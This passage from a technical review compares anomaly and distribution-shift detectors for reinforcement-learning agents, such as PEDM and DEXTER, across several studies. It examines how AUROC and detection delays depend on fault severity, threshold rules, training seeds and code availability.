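The table counts how often each detector had the higher AUROC. The "autoencoder study" is the one that introduced conditional autoencoders with a conformal threshold.

| Study | Shifts | Comparisons | PEDM higher | DEXTER higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Correlated noise | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Older dynamics shifts, minor | 10 | 1 | 9 |
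| Nasvytis and colleagues | Older dynamics shifts, severe | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Older dynamics shifts, Pusher | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Autoencoder study | Changed physical parameters | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Autoencoder study | Disturbed actions | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mittag and colleagues, follow-up | Four shared shifts, one average per environment | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Mittag and colleagues, follow-up | Remaining shifts | 15 | 12 | 3 |

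DEXTER won 50 of the 62 comparisons in the top four rows, and PEDM won 20 of the 29 in the bottom four. The choice of shifts explains much of this difference, because more than half of the 62 comparisons used correlated noise, which one-step prediction errors are poorly suited to detect. Who ran the tests may also matter, since the DEXTER and DEEDEE papers share an author, Christian Schroeder de Witt. DEXTER's advantage is clearest on correlated noise, but no team outside the DEXTER group has run the two detectors on it.

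Results on dynamics shifts conflict, possibly because the studies used faults of different sizes. DEXTER won on nine of ten minor shifts in its own paper, but it trailed PEDM by 0.780 to 0.827 at the lowest severity in the follow-up. PEDM's scores give a rough measure of fault size. In the DEXTER paper, PEDM averaged 0.65 on minor shifts and 0.93 on severe ones, so a fault on which it scores 0.827 would be intermediate. DEXTER averaged 0.74 and 0.65 on the same shifts. If both detectors' scores change linearly between the two sizes, PEDM overtakes DEXTER where both score about 0.72. The DEXTER paper's results would then also put PEDM ahead at the follow-up's lowest severity. This estimate is crude because the shifts and environments also differ between the studies.

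The findings on how fault severity affects DEXTER's score are harder to reconcile. In the DEXTER paper, the score fell as the fault grew in all five pairs on CartPole and in four of five on Reacher. In the follow-up, it rose with severity, reaching 0.962. Several differences in study design could explain the disagreement.

One difference is the kind of fault injected. The older shifts all change actions, body mass or the forces on the agent, while three of the follow-up's four shared shifts edit recorded observations. More noise or a bigger displacement makes a window of readings look more unusual without changing the agent's behaviour or ending the episode, so DEXTER's score should rise.

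The studies also differ in how much time detectors have after a fault begins. A severe fault can end a CartPole episode before DEXTER's ten-step window has filled with faulty readings. The follow-up's longer episodes leave at least 333 timesteps after the onset when they run to full length, so under 3% of ten-step windows would mix clean and faulty readings.

The DEXTER paper reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which could by itself make the reported AUROC fall as faults get stronger. Suppose that DEXTER's scores drift downward in ordinary episodes, so that a fault with almost no effect gives a raw AUROC of 0.26. The reported value would be 0.74. If a stronger fault pushed the scores up and the raw AUROC rose to 0.35, the reported value would fall to 0.65, and the detector would appear to get worse as it responded more strongly. This would also explain why the minor scores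 are so similar across faults.

However, DEXTER+C's detection times are evidence against this explanation. It raises an alarm only after its scores have stayed above the clean average for a while, and its average detection time on the minor shifts was between 42 and 54 timesteps, which suggests that the scores rose in those settings. The code for DEXTER is public, so anyone could settle the question by printing the raw AUROCs. The follow-up also compared shifted timesteps with matched clean ones, while the DEXTER paper compared them with earlier timesteps. No experiment has changed these design choices one at a time.

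### The same detector, slowest and fastest

The next table compares the mean detection delays, in timesteps, of the eight detectors that appear in both OOD-RL-Bench and the follow-up.

| Detector | OOD-RL-Bench | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Window statistics | 49.2 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 108.9 | 53.1 |
| Autoencoder | 130.3 | 30.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 131.6 | 27.1 |
| CUSUM | 145.5 | 182.5 |
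| Density estimate | 163.1 | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov detector | 261.6 | 225.3 |
| PEDM | 271.9 | 12.5 |

PEDM had the longest detection delay of the eight detectors in the benchmark and the shortest in the follow-up. In the benchmark, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score it gave to any held-out clean transition, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile of their clean scores. In the follow-up, PEDM and nearly all the others used the 95th percentile. The differences in delay in the benchmark therefore reflect the threshold rules as well as the detectors.

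The shifts and environments changed too, so PEDM's improvement can't all be attributed to the threshold rule. The other seven detectors serve as a rough control. Changes in their delays ranged from a 25% increase to a nearly fivefold reduction, while PEDM's delay fell about 22-fold. Easier conditions may well have reduced PEDM's delay by a factor of a few, but they probably don't explain the full reduction.

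The threshold rule alone can change the detection delay substantially, even when the scores and AUROC are identical. Suppose a dynamics model's residuals are independent and Gaussian, and a fault shifts their mean by one standard deviation. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the clean absolute residuals, which is 1.96 standard deviations, a faulty timestep exceeds it 17% of the time, and the first alarm comes about 5 timesteps after onset on average. If the threshold is instead the maximum of 1,500 clean absolute residuals, typically around 3.4 standard deviations, a faulty timestep exceeds it only 0.8% of the time, and the average delay is about 120 timesteps.

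The strict rule raises far fewer false alarms, about one in 1,500 clean timesteps instead of one in 20. However, the maximum it uses tends to rise as the researchers collect more clean data, so more calibration makes the detector slower to raise an alarm. A percentile stabilizes as the data grows.

A detector can have the best AUROC on a shift and still raise alarms late or never, as PEDM did on some shifts in the benchmark. On constant scaling of the dynamics, it had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.927, but took 297 timesteps to raise an alarm. Window statistics took 27, with an AUROC of 0.899. On scaling tied to the main engine, PEDM again ranked first by AUROC but raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

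DEXTER's results also depend on the alarm rule. Nasvytis and colleagues concluded that adding a CUSUM, as in DEXTER+C, significantly reduces the time needed to detect a fault. In the follow-up by Mittag and colleagues, the average detection time was 131.8 timesteps for DEXTER+C and 46.4 for plain DEXTER. However, they set DEXTER's threshold from individual clean timesteps and DEXTER+C's from the highest CUSUM total in each clean episode. If 5% of timesteps trigger an alarm independently, practically every long episode contains a false alarm, whereas only 5% of clean episodes do if 5% of episode maxima exceed the threshold. DEXTER+C therefore had to meet a much stricter limit on false alarms, so its slower detection doesn't show that the CUSUM made DEXTER worse.

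### What changes with severity

OOD-RL-Bench and its follow-up both tested LunarLander, which makes it possible to compare several shifts directly. On constant scaling, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 in the benchmark and only 0.790 in the follow-up. That looks like a failed replication until one looks at the severities. The 0.927 is for a severity of 0.8 alone, while the 0.790 is an average over five levels. The benchmark also includes a sweep:

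| Severity | Increase in every change of state | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.608 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.826 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.882 |
| 0.8 | 120% | 0.927 |

These five scores average 0.791, almost exactly the later result. The match is closer than would be expected, given that the follow-up chose its levels by their effect on the data, trained ten new policies, and added a small amount of random action during testing. The follow-up's 95% interval runs from 0.764 to 0.821. Still, the two studies agree better than their headline numbers suggest.

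The order of the detectors also held up on this environment. The table shows the two strongest detectors from the benchmark on three shifts.

| Shift on LunarLander | PEDM, benchmark | Window statistics, benchmark | PEDM, follow-up | Window statistics, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scaling | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| Gradual scaling | 0.869 | 0.799 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 0.533 | 0.733 | 0.514 |

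PEDM led all three times in both studies. On broken correlation, window statistics scored highest of the original eight detectors both times, at 0.999 and then 0.940. So for a given shift in a given environment, the leader stayed the same under new policies and new severities, even where scores dropped by 0.14 or more. This is the strongest evidence of reproducibility in these papers, though it comes from one team and probably much of the same code.

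Averages over several shifts are less stable. PEDM scored higher than window statistics in the benchmark's average over nine shifts, but lower on LunarLander in the follow-up's average over four (0.885 against 0.913). The choice of shifts alone could explain the reversal, since the follow-up's average leaves out all three shifts in the table above, where PEDM was ahead.

The benchmark and the follow-up also use the name "action-conditioned dynamics" for different faults. In the benchmark, the fault enlarges changes in state by 75% at severity 0.5 whenever the agent takes a certain action. In the follow-up, it shrinks them by 40% at the same severity. PEDM scored 0.636 on the benchmark's version in LunarLander, and 0.622 and 0.600 on the follow-up's version in Acrobot and Breakout. These scores are similar, but they come from opposite faults in different environments.

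The two studies also describe the regime switch differently. The benchmark multiplies each reading's variance by $1 + 2\sigma$ and the follow-up by $(1 + 2\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the severity. At severity 0.5, these factors are two and four. The follow-up may only be correcting the wording, since both studies come from the same team, but someone who rebuilt the test from the text would get different data depending on which paper they followed.

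### Why ten agents count for more than a thousand episodes

Two agents trained from different seeds can both solve LunarLander but fly differently. One may descend slowly and correct often, while the other drops fast and brakes late. They visit different states, so detectors fitted to their recordings learn different versions of normal behaviour, and the same fault affects the agents differently. All episodes from one agent share these traits.

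Suppose that a detector's true AUROC varies between policies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and that single-episode results vary around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The average over $P$ policies with $n$ episodes each then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Pn}.$$

More episodes shrink only the second term. With $\sigma_p = 0.03$ and $\sigma_e = 0.05$, one policy and 20 episodes give a standard error of 0.032. Raising the number of episodes to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.030, while ten policies with 20 episodes each lower it to 0.010 with a fifth as many episodes. A researcher who treated the 1,000 episodes from one policy as independent would report 0.0016, which is about 19 times too small.

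The assumed spread between policies is realistic. On LunarLander, the follow-up's intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.02 for PEDM, 0.04 for DEXTER and 0.07 for CUSUM. The averages for PEDM and DEXTER differ by 0.022, so a study with a single policy could easily have found either one ahead, although the two scores may be partly correlated across policies, which would make a reversal less likely.

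In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues tested differences between detectors by randomly flipping the sign of each policy's difference and counting how often the average was at least as large as the observed one. With a single policy there is only one sign to flip, so the result could not be significant however many episodes they ran. They fitted most learned detectors from three random seeds but fitted DEXTER only once per policy, even though its isolation forests are also random.

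OOD-RL-Bench computed its confidence intervals by resampling episodes from a single policy, so they measure the precision of the scores for that agent and don't show what the scores would be for another.

In the DEXTER paper, Nasvytis and colleagues trained a separate policy for each environment and noise level, so DEXTER's 17 wins in 18 observation-noise settings come from nine policies. A quirk of one agent couldn't have produced that record. The individual scores remain uncertain, because the researchers repeated each test with different onsets and starting states but did not retrain the agents.

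The risk of relying on one policy seems clearest in the ACTI pilot, where the estimated gain from including actions was 0.09 AUROC. In the follow-up, which used ten policies per environment and matched clean timesteps, the gain was 0.010. Because both the number of policies and the labels changed, the drop doesn't measure the effect of seeds alone, and the labels may have mattered more. When the follow-up tested false labels on clean runs, ACTI separated late timesteps from early ones, but the version without actions did not. Before-and-after labels would therefore have exaggerated the gain by raising only ACTI's score.

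All ten policies in an environment came from the same training algorithm and settings, so the intervals across seeds don't cover agents trained in another way.

### Settings that could change the order

DEEDEE has two settings that DEXTER lacks, the scale $s$ and the kernel width $\sigma$ (unrelated to the severity above). Aljaafari and colleagues list both as needing tuning, but $s$ should make no difference. An isolation forest picks random split points between a feature's smallest and largest values, so multiplying the feature by a constant leaves the splits equivalent.

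The kernel width matters more. For uncorrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of squared differences in DEEDEE's similarity measure averages 18. If $\sigma^2 = 18$, a typical window has a similarity of 0.37 (before scaling by $s$) and one with twice the sum has 0.14, so the forest can tell them apart. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, both values are practically zero. A narrow kernel can therefore detect readings that have become unusually alike, but not ones that have become unusually different. Knowing the faults in advance would help in choosing the width.

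Aljaafari and colleagues don't report how sensitive their results are to the width. They also leave unclear whether their training data contained anomalies. They describe episodes in which an anomaly begins partway through, then write that they generated the training data by "this procedure". That may only be loose wording, but training on anomalies would affect every detector they fitted themselves.

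DEXTER's main setting is the length of its window. Nasvytis and colleagues chose ten timesteps as a compromise between informative features and quick detection, but didn't report results for other lengths. In a reading that is pure noise, 1-step correlation with a weight of 0.95 makes the spread of the window average 2.9 times larger with ten timesteps and 5.0 times larger with fifty. A fifty-step window should therefore detect such noise more clearly, but it wouldn't contain only correlated noise until 49 timesteps after the onset. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge the fixed length as a limitation and suggest combining windows of several sizes. The follow-up by Mittag and colleagues describes DEXTER's windows as "fixed-width" but doesn't give the width, so it isn't certain that they tested the same version.

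They were more open about their own detector, ACTI. They decided in advance to average over 20 timesteps, and also reported how it performed with averages over 1, 5, 10 and 50.

### What others can rerun

Danesh and Fern link to public code for their shifted environments and for RIQN. Nasvytis and colleagues have released the code for DEXTER, including what they believe is the first Python version of the two changepoint detectors, which previously existed as an R package. Aljaafari and colleagues also used the Python version, so an error in the translation from R would affect both papers. Aljaafari and colleagues promise to release their code for DEEDEE, but their paper contains no link to it.

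OOD-RL-Bench has the most complete release, which includes the framework, the trained LunarLander policy, the configuration files and the results for each combination of detector and shift. Each run also records its random seeds and software versions. Because the policy is available, another team can rescore the same agent under a new threshold rule instead of training a similar one that may behave differently. Mittag and colleagues also describe the follow-up's code, policies and results as open source, but the paper doesn't say where to find them.

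Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that designers can tune new detectors to the nine public shifts, deliberately or not, so rising scores may no longer mean better detection of unknown faults. They recommend testing on families of faults that the designers have never seen.
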